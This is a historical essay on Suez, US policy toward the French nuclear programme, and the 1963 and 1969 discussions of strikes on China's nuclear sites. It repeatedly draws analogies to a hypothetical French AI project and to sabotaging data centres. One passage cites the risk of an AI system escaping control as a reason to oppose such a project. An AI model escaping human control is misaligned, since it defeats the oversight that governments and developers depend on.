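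Even so, many historians believe that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader who had dictated the letters, mistakenly concluded that nuclear bluffs worked, and that this encouraged him over Berlin and Cuba. The United States may have made the Soviet threat look more effective than it was by pressing its allies to retreat while the Soviet Union was threatening them.

Eden and Mollet also used the Soviet danger to try to bring Washington back to their side. On 7 November Eden told Eisenhower that Russian aircraft had attacked British air facilities. Maloney found weaker evidence: a British reconnaissance plane shot down over Syria and an unidentified jet over Cyprus. The same day, Eisenhower asked Eden to postpone a planned visit to Washington with Mollet. By 13 November the British and French governments were sending what Eisenhower called "alarming messages", arguing that Russia was moving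 into the region, that the Americans were missing the point, and that the United States would antagonise the Arabs if it did not help to stop this. Eisenhower's answer was to have American embassies talk to "those governments", apparently the Arab ones, about the economic and cultural help that would follow a satisfactory settlement, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation Between the President and the Acting Secretary*. The warnings did not win Britain easier terms, and it got no dollars until it agreed to withdraw.

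### The venture and the territory

Eisenhower stopped his allies' expedition but committed to defending Britain and France themselves. These were, respectively, the fourth and first of the five responses a patron can choose from. He refused the fifth, joint action with Moscow, although the Soviet and American positions on the expedition were very close. The promise to defend London and Paris did not depend on Washington agreeing with what their governments were doing, and it did not entitle them to American help in doing it.

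Eisenhower could more easily separate the expedition from the defense of his allies' home territory because the North Atlantic Treaty covered that territory but not Egypt. French leaders disliked that limit. Another cable published by the State Department shows that, shortly before the war, the American embassy in Paris expected them to repeat their argument that the alliance could not stop at a line on the map. A French AI project would be on French soil, so the same separation would apply only before an attack, when an American president could still press Paris to shut the project down, or after sabotage too small or too obscure to count as an attack on France.

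Eisenhower also had an easy justification for opposing his allies at Suez. They had deceived him and invaded another country, and most of the world had voted against them at the United Nations. An ally that was only training a model would have done nothing comparable, so Washington would need a different reason to oppose it, such as the danger that the system would escape control.

### What London and Paris concluded

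Eden resigned in January 1957, and Macmillan, who had watched the reserves fall, replaced him. He set out at once to repair relations with Washington. In March he met Eisenhower in Bermuda, where the United States agreed to supply Britain with missiles. TIME's *Turn of the Screw* noted the irony that Britain might soon be able to give Russia the warning that Bulganin had given Britain. In 1958 the two countries agreed to share information on nuclear weapon design. Britain kept its own bomb and tested its first hydrogen weapon in 1957, but it came to depend on American missiles to deliver its warheads. British governments have rarely risked an open break with Washington since. The bargain brought Britain technology that no other ally received, and it gave the United States more ways to refuse British requests.

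The French drew the opposite conclusion, that they needed more independence from the United States. Washington had used its power against them, and London had stopped the operation while French officers still wanted to go on. Pineau later recalled that the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, who was in Paris on 6 November, told Mollet that Europe would be his revenge. France signed the treaty creating the European Economic Community the following March, though the negotiations had begun well before Suez. France also sought independence through nuclear weapons.

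Mollet had taken office early in 1956 with little enthusiasm for a French bomb. On 30 November, while French troops were still in Egypt, his government approved a secret agreement between the defence ministry and the French atomic energy commission on preparing for a nuclear test. In December it set up a secret committee on the military uses of atomic energy. France exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960, and Washington's treatment of the programme became another test of the alliance.

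France's nuclear weapons programme was well under way before Suez. As prime minister, Pierre Mendès France approved secret preparatory work in December 1954, and France's first plutonium-producing reactor, at Marcoule, began operating in January 1956. Lawrence Scheinman's 1965 study of French atomic policy traces the bomb largely to a small group of officials, officers and politicians who kept the work going through changes of government. Jacques Hymans, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), gives the central role to Mendès France's decision.

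Most historians therefore credit Suez with speeding up the French bomb. Its main effect was probably political: it won over a government that might otherwise have hesitated and gave the programme's supporters an argument that was hard to rebut. Nobody can say how many months that saved. Félix Gaillard, prime minister in early 1958, still had to order preparations for a test, and Charles de Gaulle, who took power that June, would very likely have built the weapon anyway.

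## Kennedy and the French bomb

France had tested three nuclear devices by the time John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961. He could no longer stop the French from getting the bomb, but he could try to prevent them from building a force that de Gaulle might use without asking anyone. His government withheld help and offered substitutes for a French force, but France built one anyway. Throughout, Washington promised to defend France against the Soviet Union.

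### Why Washington objected

On 21 April 1961, three months after taking office, Kennedy approved National Security Action Memorandum 40, a directive that came out of a NATO review led by Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state. Under the text in the Office of the Historian's *Policy Directive*, the United States would not help the French attain a nuclear weapons capability. It would respond to their interest in nuclear matters in other ways, such as committing five submarines armed with Polaris missiles to NATO and trying to agree guidelines with its allies on when to use nuclear weapons. The drafters also hoped that Britain, which already had the bomb, would eventually leave "the nuclear deterrent business".

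They cared most about control. They thought it vital that no ally could veto the use of most American nuclear weapons, and "most important" that Washington could veto the use of any other country's weapons in Europe. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, made the military argument for this unequal arrangement in a secret speech to NATO ministers in Athens in May 1962. He gave a public version that summer at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor.

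McNamara (1962) said at Ann Arbor, in *“No Cities” Speech by Sec. of Defense McNamara*, that in a nuclear war the alliance should try to destroy the enemy's forces and not its population. The United States would hold back enough weapons to destroy Soviet cities later, which would give Moscow a strong reason to spare Western ones. Such a plan needs a single commander. If a French president, acting alone, had bombed Moscow in the first hour, the Soviet leaders would have lost their capital and much of their reason to spare Paris or New York.

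McNamara thought that small national nuclear forces would not even deter an attack. He argued that France would be committing suicide if it used its weapons on Soviet cities, and would hardly affect the war if it used them on military targets. He called such forces "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". Every new force would also encourage other countries to build their own.

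Some senior officials worried that a French force might "trigger" a nuclear war, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*. This was an extreme form of the fear of entrapment, because a French strike could have drawn the United States into a nuclear war it had not decided to fight. Some French supporters of the force liked it for the same reason, since the Soviets would have to be more careful with France if they knew that a French strike could bring in the Americans.

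Kennedy worried about Germany at least as much as about France. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, and American help to France would have made that promise look unfair in Bonn. On 6 May 1961 Kennedy wrote to Macmillan, the British prime minister, that such help would shake NATO and be a "major reversal" of American opposition to new nuclear programmes, according to the summary in the Wilson Center's *State Department Telegram 5245 to US Embassy United Kingdom* (1961). William Burr's *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (2011) quotes the same letter, where Kennedy added that helping France would make the Germans significantly more likely to want their own weapons.

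In September 1962 Kennedy took the British defence minister, Peter Thorneycroft, to see the American rocket laboratories at Huntsville, Alabama. Thorneycroft doubted the reports of German nuclear ambitions. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Nuclear Problems in Europe* (1962), Kennedy replied that if Germany broke the 1954 agreement, the United States would have to reconsider keeping troops in Europe and might even have to "haul out". He said this to a British minister, so it was not yet a threat to Germany, but it would have been alliance coercion if he had repeated it in Bonn. He distrusted French intentions too, but in that conversation he did not suggest abandoning France.

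McNamara explained on the same trip why he could accept a British force and not a French one. Britain controlled its own weapons but planned its targets jointly with the Americans. He found that tolerable because the two governments understood each other and had broadly the same aims, which he could not take for granted with the French. This weakens his public argument, since a British force was also small and a British prime minister could also have started a war with it. McNamara objected to the French force partly because he trusted the French government less, and an American president might well make the same distinction between a British AI project and a French one.

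### The French answer

De Gaulle doubted that the United States would keep its promise. Time's *The Allies After Nassau* described his "unswerving conviction" that if the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe, no country would invite nuclear devastation unless it had been attacked itself. The French often asked whether an American president would trade New York for Paris. The doubt had grown more reasonable since 1949, because Soviet missiles could now reach American cities. France had also seen at Suez how far American and French interests could diverge.

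Pierre Gallois, a French air force general, gave the other half of the reply in *Stratégie de l'âge nucléaire* (1960). He argued that a weak country can deter a strong one without matching its forces, as long as it can do more damage than its conquest would be worth. This idea became known as *proportional deterrence*. By this reasoning, Soviet leaders might accept enormous losses to defeat the United States, their only equal, but they would not accept losing Moscow and Leningrad to occupy France.

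The disagreement is easier to see as a formula. An attacker holds back if *p* × *D* is greater than *V*, where *V* is the value of the conquest to the attacker, *D* is the damage that retaliation would do, and *p* is the probability the attacker assigns to retaliation. Suppose that France is worth 10 to the Soviet Union and that a French force could do damage of 20. The French force then deters the Soviets if they think the chance of its use is above 50%. If the American arsenal could do damage of 1,000, it deters them at any chance above 1%.

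Gallois thought that *p* was high when a country was avenging its own destruction and close to zero when it was avenging someone else's. McNamara disagreed on both counts. He found it hard to believe a French threat that would be suicidal to carry out, and said the United States cared as much about the Soviet weapons that could reach Western Europe as about those that could reach America. He also doubted that the French could do much damage, since the Soviets might destroy a small force on the ground or shoot it down.

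The numbers in the example are invented, but they show how both men could have been partly right. An American promise that nobody quite believed might still deter the Soviet Union better than a believable French threat, but it would not reassure a French president who wanted to be certain. Denis Healey, who became Britain's defence secretary in 1964, later wrote that American retaliation needed to be only 5% credible to deter the Russians, but 95% credible to reassure the Europeans.

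France wanted more than safety. During Eisenhower's presidency, it had refused to let the United States keep nuclear weapons on French soil for any forces unless France had primary control of them, and it demanded equal treatment in nuclear matters, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. A firmer American guarantee would not have met the demand for equal treatment.

### Refusals and offers

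The simplest way to oppose the French force was to refuse to help with it. Eisenhower had been willing to share nuclear technology with France, but the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts the transfer of American nuclear secrets, prevented this, and Dulles was in no hurry to change the law. Under Kennedy, some Pentagon officials still wanted to help, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk opposed them. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, however, Kennedy asked Congress to approve an agreement to exchange secret information with France about training, military planning, protection against nuclear weapons and the operation of delivery systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. The agreement did not cover weapon design.

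Lyndon Johnson, Kennedy's successor, made the ban formal in April 1964. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* covered French warheads and the missiles and aircraft to carry them. It restricted equipment sales, joint research and exchanges between private companies, including those through third parties, if they were likely to significantly affect the timing, quality or cost of the French force. Restrictions on selling AI processors to an ally would work in much the same way. American intelligence agencies also put significant effort into spying on the French program from the early Cold War until the mid-1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2006), a research institute that collects declassified documents.

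France was so far along that refusing help could only make its nuclear force slower and more expensive to build. French bombers with nuclear weapons went on alert in October 1964, six months after Johnson's order. But French officials later asked for American help specifically to save "time and money", so the refusal had probably caused some delay and added some cost.

#### The multilateral force

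Kennedy's main substitute was the *multilateral force*, or MLF, a fleet of ships carrying Polaris missiles that NATO members would own together and run with multinational crews. The best-known version would have had 25 ships with eight missiles each. The idea dated from the end of Eisenhower's presidency. Kennedy's 1961 directive left room for it, provided that no single country owned or controlled the missiles and that the allies strengthened their conventional forces first.

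McNamara admitted to Thorneycroft that the proposed force had little military value. He thought there might be a political case for it, partly because some allies wanted a safeguard against "the remote risk of America standing aside". But a force with an American veto would not protect them against that risk, and McNamara thought a force without one could bring serious risks of its own. Neither design could satisfy both Washington and Paris. According to the British record, other American officials were less cautious than McNamara and Kennedy about a European force.

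The ministers who met at Athens in May 1962 treated the scheme as nearly abandoned. Time's *NATO* had called it "virtually dead" before the conference began, because Britain had its own bomb and de Gaulle was building his. The Americans revived it at the end of that year, now mainly with Germany in mind. A letter in the Office of the Historian's collection pressed Britain to join and warned of a "very real possibility" of French and German cooperation on nuclear weapons. Another, published by the Wilson Center, called the Germans "the heart of the problem".

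Britain never joined, and Johnson stopped pressing the allies at the end of 1964. McNamara proposed a committee of defence ministers instead, which led to the Nuclear Planning Group. NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group* (2017) lists the seven countries at the group's first meeting, in Washington in April 1967, and France was not among them. The group gave allies a say in planning but no weapons. That was enough for West Germany, which had wanted to be consulted, but it offered de Gaulle nothing he had asked for.

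#### Nassau

Britain had planned to keep its ageing bombers useful by arming them with Skybolt, an American missile that an aircraft could launch from a distance. Late in 1962 McNamara cancelled it as too expensive and unreliable. Macmillan, whose government had staked its nuclear policy on the missile, met Kennedy at Nassau that December and asked for the submarine-launched Polaris instead. Kennedy agreed, on terms that Britain would build its own submarines and warheads and assign the force to NATO, but could use it alone when its "supreme national interests" were at stake.

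This broke the 1961 directive, which said that if the United States did not need Skybolt for itself, it should not keep the British bombers going with Skybolt or by any other means. The directive also ruled out helping European governments buy missiles of this kind for national forces, even forces assigned to NATO. Kennedy set the policy aside in a few days of talks because a friendly prime minister was in trouble at home.

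Kennedy then offered de Gaulle Polaris on similar terms. De Gaulle promised to "reflect", while French officials boasted that the cancellation of Skybolt had vindicated their decision to build their own delivery systems. De Gaulle refused the offer at a press conference on 14 January 1963, saying that France had neither the submarines to launch the missiles nor the warheads to arm them, and that putting its force under NATO would contradict the whole purpose of having one. At the same press conference he vetoed Britain's application to join the European Economic Community. Eight days later he signed a treaty of friendship with West Germany, which worried the Americans further.

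The offer was worth much less to France than to Britain. Britain had already tested hydrogen bombs and could expect American help with its warheads, while France would have had no warheads to put on the missiles for years. De Gaulle had also just seen the United States cancel a weapon that an ally depended on. Even if the offer had included warheads, he would have needed the freedom to use them as he chose, and Washington did not want to give him that.

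#### The test ban

Kennedy tried once more in the summer of 1963, when American, British and Soviet negotiators were meeting in Moscow to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. In the same talks, Kennedy's envoy sounded out the Soviet leader about China's programme. France still needed large tests to develop a hydrogen bomb. In late July Kennedy wrote to de Gaulle that if France accepted the ban, the United States would look for ways to make French tests in the atmosphere unnecessary, which implied sharing technical information.

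De Gaulle refused on 29 July. The treaty would have stopped French tests after the Americans and Russians had finished most of theirs, and it left the American and Soviet arsenals as large as before. Kennedy's offer was also vague about what France would receive, and Congress could have objected to it. American officials were still considering the idea on 8 August, when the undersecretary of state, George Ball, sent Kennedy a memorandum entitled "A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle". France never signed the treaty and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974.

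The test ban was the closest Kennedy came to acting jointly with the Soviet Union against the French programme. The two powers agreed a limit that suited them both and then asked France to accept it. They did not force France to join, and it faced only criticism for staying out. Washington and Beijing might be less tolerant of a French developer that ignored an AI agreement between them.

### A Soviet strike on the French force

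McNamara said publicly that a French nuclear force might get France attacked. He told an audience in Ann Arbor that if a major enemy believed there was "a substantial likelihood" of a country using a small force independently, that force "would be inviting a preemptive first strike against it". His reasoning resembles MAIM's, but he was describing a crisis in which the Soviets expected French bombers to take off soon, not an attack on an unfinished programme.

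He used the danger as an argument against building the force, but he did not say that the United States would stand aside if the strike came. Elsewhere in the speech he promised that American nuclear forces would respond to Soviet ones "wherever they are and whatever their targets", which, taken literally, would have covered a nuclear strike on French airfields. At Athens, the American and British governments had given the allies similar "firm assurances" that their strategic forces would defend the alliance against threats too large for NATO's own forces.

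These promises applied less clearly to a smaller attack. Under the 1961 directive, Kennedy was to make clear that he would use nuclear weapons after an "unmistakable nuclear attack" on NATO forces in Europe, or if non-nuclear forces were about to overwhelm them. A raid with conventional bombs on the plutonium reactors at Marcoule would have met neither condition, and an explosion that looked like an accident would have fallen even further short. The raid would still have been an attack on French territory, but the directive did not deal with attacks on nuclear plants.

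Neither the directive nor the speech shows whether American officials privately considered how to answer such a raid, or expected one. The omission is only weak evidence that they did not, because officials would have kept that kind of planning in other files. Kennedy and McNamara were also not responding to a Soviet ultimatum about the French bomb. Their policy shows what a patron may do about a programme it dislikes when its rival is not demanding a decision, but gives only a hint of what it would do under a direct threat.

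### Secret help

Richard Nixon reversed the policy soon after he became president in 1969. He and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, thought a better French nuclear force would strengthen the West against the Soviet Union. By then the force existed, so refusing help could no longer prevent it. In December 1969 the French armaments ministry asked the Pentagon for help with its missiles, and in February 1970 Nixon told President Georges Pompidou, de Gaulle's successor, that they could discuss the "nuclear question". Kissinger then instructed the Pentagon to follow "the President's decision to be forthcoming".

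Officials argued for a year about how far to go. The defense secretary, Melvin Laird, was willing to help make French missiles more reliable but wary of sharing a navigation system that would have made them accurate enough to hit Soviet weapons. Gerard Smith, the head of the American arms control agency, told Kissinger "please don't", because the help could harm arms talks with Moscow and relations with Germany. In March 1971 Nixon approved what the White House called "minimal aid", under which American engineers would help the French improve their existing missiles but not develop new ones. The French sent descriptions of their technical problems, and the Americans replied with advice.

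The French soon asked for more. Their defence minister, Robert Galley, came to the United States secretly in July and August 1973 to ask for help with multiple warheads, with hardening warheads against Soviet defences, and with moving French tests underground. He also asked for "negative guidance" on a warhead's trigger, in which the French would describe a design and the Americans would tell them whether they were on the wrong track, without handing over a design of their own. Kissinger believed this did not need Congress's consent.

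John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, thought that France had the "worst nuclear program in the world" and could go faster with help. Kissinger wanted France to have a good deterrent, but he thought the real return for the United States would be "the basic orientation of French policy". He planned to make Galley "drool" while giving him little at first, and to use French hopes of overtaking Britain to "keep Europe from developing their unity as a bloc against us". American help gave the United States a new kind of leverage over France, which could now lose that help in a quarrel.

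The leverage had limits. After France and the United States fell out over the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, an American defence attaché warned Galley that French policies were undermining the earlier understandings, and talks on the most sensitive requests stalled. But work on missiles continued, and in June 1975 President Gerald Ford approved further help, including information on multiple warheads. It is still unclear whether, or when, the French received official negative guidance. In 1975 White House officials were telling them that the Atomic Energy Act was an obstacle to giving it.

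Washington kept the help secret partly because other allies might have asked for the same. It had also just ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and helping France with warhead designs would have made its support for the treaty look insincere. The secret lasted until 1989, when the Princeton political scientist Richard Ullman published "The Covert French Connection" in *Foreign Policy*, based on interviews with more than 100 former officials. His sources said the help began in 1973. The declassified documents Burr collected date Nixon's decisions to 1970 and 1971, while the White House said in 1989 that the cooperation had resumed in 1972 under Kennedy's 1961 agreement.

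Ullman thought the arrangement had almost certainly broken American law but had also strengthened NATO. The White House denied any breach. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989), the French government confirmed receiving technical help but insisted that its forces did not depend on "foreign technologies" and that its decisions remained its own.

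## China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1969

In July 1963 Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to the Soviet Union, to Moscow to negotiate the test ban. Kennedy also wanted him to find out privately whether the Soviet Union would act against China's nuclear programme, which was about a year from its first test, or accept American action against it. Six years later a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official a very similar question.

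In 1963 the United States, China's rival, sounded out the Soviet Union about China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union was China's patron and had signed a treaty of alliance with it in 1950, but by 1969 it was threatening China itself. The United States had no treaty with China and no embassy in Beijing, and it had promised to defend Beijing's enemies on Taiwan. Neither the American nor the Soviet approach led to an attack.

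### Why Kennedy wanted Moscow's help

Mao Zedong ordered a full nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over Quemoy and Matsu. The Soviet Union helped at first, but it began withdrawing its aid in 1959 and never delivered the sample bomb it had promised. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) shows that President Kennedy was far more alarmed by the programme than many of his experts were. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president thought a Chinese bomb would be "intolerable". The same month Kennedy told the National Security Council that the main purpose of a test ban was to stop or delay China's programme.

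Harriman wrote to Kennedy that if Washington and Moscow agreed on the treaty, they could together compel China to stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary".

In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Pentagon a list of ways to force China to comply. The options ranged from propaganda to the use of a single tactical nuclear weapon, and included a blockade and sabotage by Chinese Nationalist forces from Taiwan. The chiefs thought it "unrealistic" for the United States to use open force alone, because China might retaliate and the world would condemn the attack. They were more hopeful about acting with Soviet cooperation, which they thought might decide whether China escalated or quickly gave in. For this to work, Moscow had to make clear that it would not come to China's aid, but it did not have to supply any aircraft.

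In return, the Soviets wanted a concession on the multilateral force, a proposed NATO missile fleet. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, complained about it when Bundy raised China with him in May. Kennedy suggested at a cabinet meeting that he might give up the fleet as part of an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Secretary of State Rusk objected that this was impossible for the moment because the fleet "involved the Allies so deeply." William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, said a year later that Kennedy had been willing to give up the fleet in exchange for Soviet help against China, including physical action if necessary. According to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014), another of Foster's statements suggests that officials were interested in working with Moscow to arrange an "accidental" bombing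 of Chinese nuclear facilities.

Foster's account may make the idea sound firmer than it was, because he was recalling conversations in which Kennedy liked to think out loud. Still, Kennedy did consider giving up a project meant for his allies in exchange for a rival's help against a third country, and the allies had no part in that discussion.

### Khrushchev's answer

After Harriman reached Moscow on 14 July, Kennedy instructed him to tell Khrushchev that even a small Chinese nuclear force could be very dangerous to everyone, and to find out whether Khrushchev was willing "either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action".

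Historians disagree about what Kennedy meant by "action". Burr and Richelson think he had in mind political pressure and, if that failed, force. Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of Kennedy's foreign policy, doubts that he had anything specific in mind. The planning around the trip makes it more likely that he was considering force. One Pentagon official had drafted a paper for it that ended in joint American and Soviet air strikes, and on 31 July another asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional attack. But the instruction was loose enough for Harriman to raise the subject without proposing a war.

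Harriman raised it often. Partway through the talks, he reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department of State* that he had pressed both Khrushchev and the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, "so far without anything to show for it". He had also used the spread of nuclear weapons in general to "hammer away at China", but he now wanted to drop that subject because the Soviets would answer by attacking the multilateral force.

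Khrushchev and Harriman talked again on 26 July, the day after the negotiators initialled the test ban, according to the Office of the Historian. Khrushchev played down his quarrel with Mao and rejected the idea that a Chinese bomb could threaten the Soviet Union. He expected China to become "more restrained" once it had nuclear weapons, because the countries without them always shouted the loudest.

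Khrushchev was probably hiding some concern. That September Thomas Hughes, head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, concluded that the Soviet leadership was "clearly against" a Chinese bomb (Hughes (1963), in *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*). But Khrushchev had strong reasons not to discuss this with an American. A Chinese delegation led by Deng Xiaoping had just broken off bitter talks in Moscow, and the split had dismayed some of Khrushchev's colleagues. Burr and Richelson think a leak would have badly damaged his standing among the world's communist parties, since he would have been plotting with capitalists against a fellow socialist state.

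Khrushchev also had a safer way to put pressure on Mao. Harriman suspected that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign the test ban, so that China would be alone in refusing. The foreign editor of *Pravda* told Harriman much the same, speaking of getting "all 130 countries" to join. France's refusal to sign spoiled this plan, and Khrushchev cited it as a reason he could not isolate Beijing.

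The 1950 treaty required China and the Soviet Union to help each other if Japan, or any state allied with Japan, attacked one of them and caused a war. The United States was Japan's ally, so an American air raid on China might well have obliged the Soviet Union to help. In September 1958, during a crisis over Quemoy, Khrushchev had written to Eisenhower that an attack on China would be an attack on the Soviet Union. He does not seem to have repeated this to Harriman.

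Of the five responses open to a patron, Khrushchev's was closest to standing aside. He did not promise to defend the Chinese programme or warn the Americans against attacking it, but he also did not give them the permission they had come to ask for. Their military advisers had told them that Soviet consent might decide whether a strike led to war, and they left without knowing what Moscow would do. An American president might protect a French AI project in the same way, by declining to tell Beijing that it was free to attack. This would commit him to little, but it would work only on a rival reluctant to act alone.

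### The decision not to attack alone

American planning continued after the Moscow talks, and in December 1963 the Joint Chiefs finished their plan for a conventional air attack on China's nuclear sites. The attack would have needed so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites. That proposal apparently went no further.

In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, Chiang Kai-shek, came to Washington and proposed sending commandos against China's nuclear sites, with the United States providing transport and technical help. Kennedy wondered whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou, a nuclear site deep inside China, without being shot down. He had backed the failed landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, and wanted better intelligence before acting. The two governments set up a joint planning group, whose work is still secret.

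The most thorough study came from Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff. He argued that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American forces could reach China and Chinese forces could not reach the United States. China would therefore remain cautious. An attack might remove India's and Japan's reasons for building their own bombs, but it would set China back only four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He also warned that American intelligence might not have found all the targets.

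He was right to worry. China's first bomb used uranium enriched at Lanzhou, but American analysts believed it would need plutonium from a reactor they thought was at Baotou. They knew about the Lanzhou plant but thought it was behind schedule, although it had produced its first suitable uranium by mid-January 1964. Commandos who destroyed Baotou might have done serious damage and still left China with enough uranium for a bomb. A government choosing which of several foreign data centres to disable could easily make the same kind of mistake.

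On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers told him they would rather let China test a bomb than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would consider attacking the sites only if the United States and China were already fighting, but they wanted to ask Moscow once more about joint action. Johnson agreed. Ten days later, Bundy again asked Dobrynin for a private talk on the subject. Dobrynin blamed the Sino-Soviet split on Mao's megalomania, but he took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance for either superpower. China tested its first device on 16 October.

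The Soviet refusal seems to have played a slightly smaller role than Burr and Richelson think. They believe it effectively settled the argument, but Johnson had rejected an attack without Soviet support before Dobrynin answered, although the earlier refusals had already led American officials to expect little. Dobrynin's answer therefore ruled out joint action, the only kind Johnson was still considering. Johnson also wanted to avoid an attack because he was running for re-election as the candidate of peace and did not want the war in Vietnam to become a war with China. After the test, Chiang Kai-shek demanded strikes on the Chinese sites, and Washington gave him the usual assurances that American nuclear forces would deter Beijing.

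### Davydov's question

By 1969 the Soviet Union and China were fighting each other. On 2 March Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed dozens of soldiers. The Soviets retaliated on 15 March. Clashes continued into the summer, including a particularly bloody one on 13 August on the border of Xinjiang, in China's far west.

Five days later Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working under cover as a Soviet diplomat, asked William Stearman, a Vietnam specialist at the State Department, how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. Davydov assured Stearman that the question was serious. According to Stearman's memorandum, Davydov said that a strike would remove the Chinese nuclear threat for decades and discredit Mao so badly that his opponents could take over. He also asked what the United States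 would do if China appealed to it for help. Stearman replied that the United States would be very concerned about any serious threat to peace, but wanted to stay out of a conflict between China and the Soviet Union.

The State Department published this and many related records over the following decades. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001), a collection of 28 documents, leaves open whether Davydov was helping to intimidate China, testing the American reaction to a real plan, or both. Other Soviet officials also made threats. A Soviet general in Tehran said Moscow would not hesitate to use nuclear weapons if China attacked with major forces, and Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet official at the United Nations, said the Chinese were wrong to think otherwise.

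American officials disagreed about how seriously to take this. In September, Secretary of State William Rogers sent Nixon an analysis that treated Davydov's question as a "curiosity" and put the chance of an attack below 50 percent. Kissinger wrote on another document that the "Soviets would not ask such questions lightly."

### How Washington responded

Nixon had begun to form a view before Davydov asked. On 14 August he told the National Security Council that the Soviets were the more aggressive of the two communist powers. According to Kissinger's memoirs, he also startled his cabinet by saying that it was against American interests to let China be "smashed" in a war. He sounds more tentative in the published minutes, where he doubted that the United States should let the Soviets defeat China and asked his advisers to consider whether a weak or a strong China would make the world safer.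 He did not say what the United States would do to prevent a Chinese defeat.

Within days Allen Whiting, a China scholar who had seen the latest secret intelligence, briefed Kissinger on the Soviet build-up near the border. Whiting feared that the Soviets would soon attack China, perhaps with nuclear weapons. He suggested steps to deter an attack and to convince Beijing that Washington was not secretly helping Moscow. He also thought China's fear gave the United States an opportunity to approach Beijing. His warning led Kissinger's staff to make highly secret plans in case the Soviet Union and China went to war.

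William Hyland, a Soviet specialist on Kissinger's staff, wrote on 28 August that a limited Sino-Soviet war would be "by no means a disaster for the US" and might provide a "solution" to the problem of China's nuclear weapons. Kissinger called the memorandum first-rate. But the next day, academic consultants at the State Department warned that even a non-nuclear Soviet strike could strengthen Mao and destabilise both Asia and Europe, and they urged the government to avoid "any whiff of collusion".

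By then it was public that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a pre-emptive strike on China. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, had told journalists so on 27 August, according to CNA, an American research organisation. He may have meant to embarrass the Soviets, but it is unclear whether he was carrying out a policy.

Elliot Richardson, Rogers's deputy, gave the main official response on 5 September, in a speech to the American Political Science Association. He said that the United States did not want to exploit the quarrel and that the ideological dispute was none of its business, but that it would be "deeply concerned" if the quarrel grew into a massive breach of international peace. Richardson was signaling to Moscow that Washington did not approve of an attack, but he mentioned no consequences. This was a mild warning to a rival from a government that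 had no duty to protect China.

On 29 September, with the crisis already easing, Kissinger proposed a slightly firmer response. He told Nixon that the Soviets were "using us" to give the impression that they were secretly consulting Washington, and asked permission to have American diplomats around the world deplore the reports of a Soviet plan to strike. Nixon initialled the request, but Burr could not establish whether the instruction ever went out.

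Kissinger had noticed that Moscow could benefit from asking how Washington would respond to a strike on China, whatever the answer. If Beijing believed that the superpowers were discussing its destruction, it would feel more alone. China could use the same tactic against France, perhaps in the talks on superintelligence that Washington and Beijing agreed to hold in 2026. Chinese diplomats could ask what the United States would do about a strike on a French project, then let Paris find out that they had asked. Washington would have to reject the idea in public or leave the French to suspect a deal.

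### Did Nixon threaten Soviet cities?

Some later accounts give the United States a much larger role. In May 2010 the *Daily Telegraph* reported on an article by the Chinese historian Liu Chenshan in a publication approved by the Communist Party. Liu wrote that Soviet diplomats asked Washington to stay neutral during a nuclear attack on China, and that Moscow backed down because Washington threatened in reply to fire nuclear missiles at 130 Soviet cities. He expected other scholars to dispute his account.

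Parts of the story have good support. A Soviet official did ask about an attack, and Nixon told his advisers that he did not want China defeated. In October 1969 he secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces, which Soviet intelligence could have noticed. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri, 2003) concludes that Nixon wanted to frighten Moscow into helping him end the Vietnam war. The alert came too late to explain why the Soviets had not attacked in August or September. A Soviet leader could still have mistakenly connected it with China, and a story about that misunderstanding could have grown into Liu's account, but this is only a guess.

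The threat itself has no comparable support. None of the 28 documents in Burr's collection describes it, and nobody appears to have produced an American or Soviet record of it. Kissinger's memoirs quote Richardson's speech but do not claim that Nixon made a threat. The lack of records is weak evidence by itself, because Nixon and Kissinger hid a great deal from their own government. Kissinger's memorandum of 29 September is stronger evidence against the threat, because it asks Nixon's permission to have diplomats call the Soviet plan deplorable. Kissinger would hardly have needed that permission if Nixon had already threatened to destroy 130 cities.

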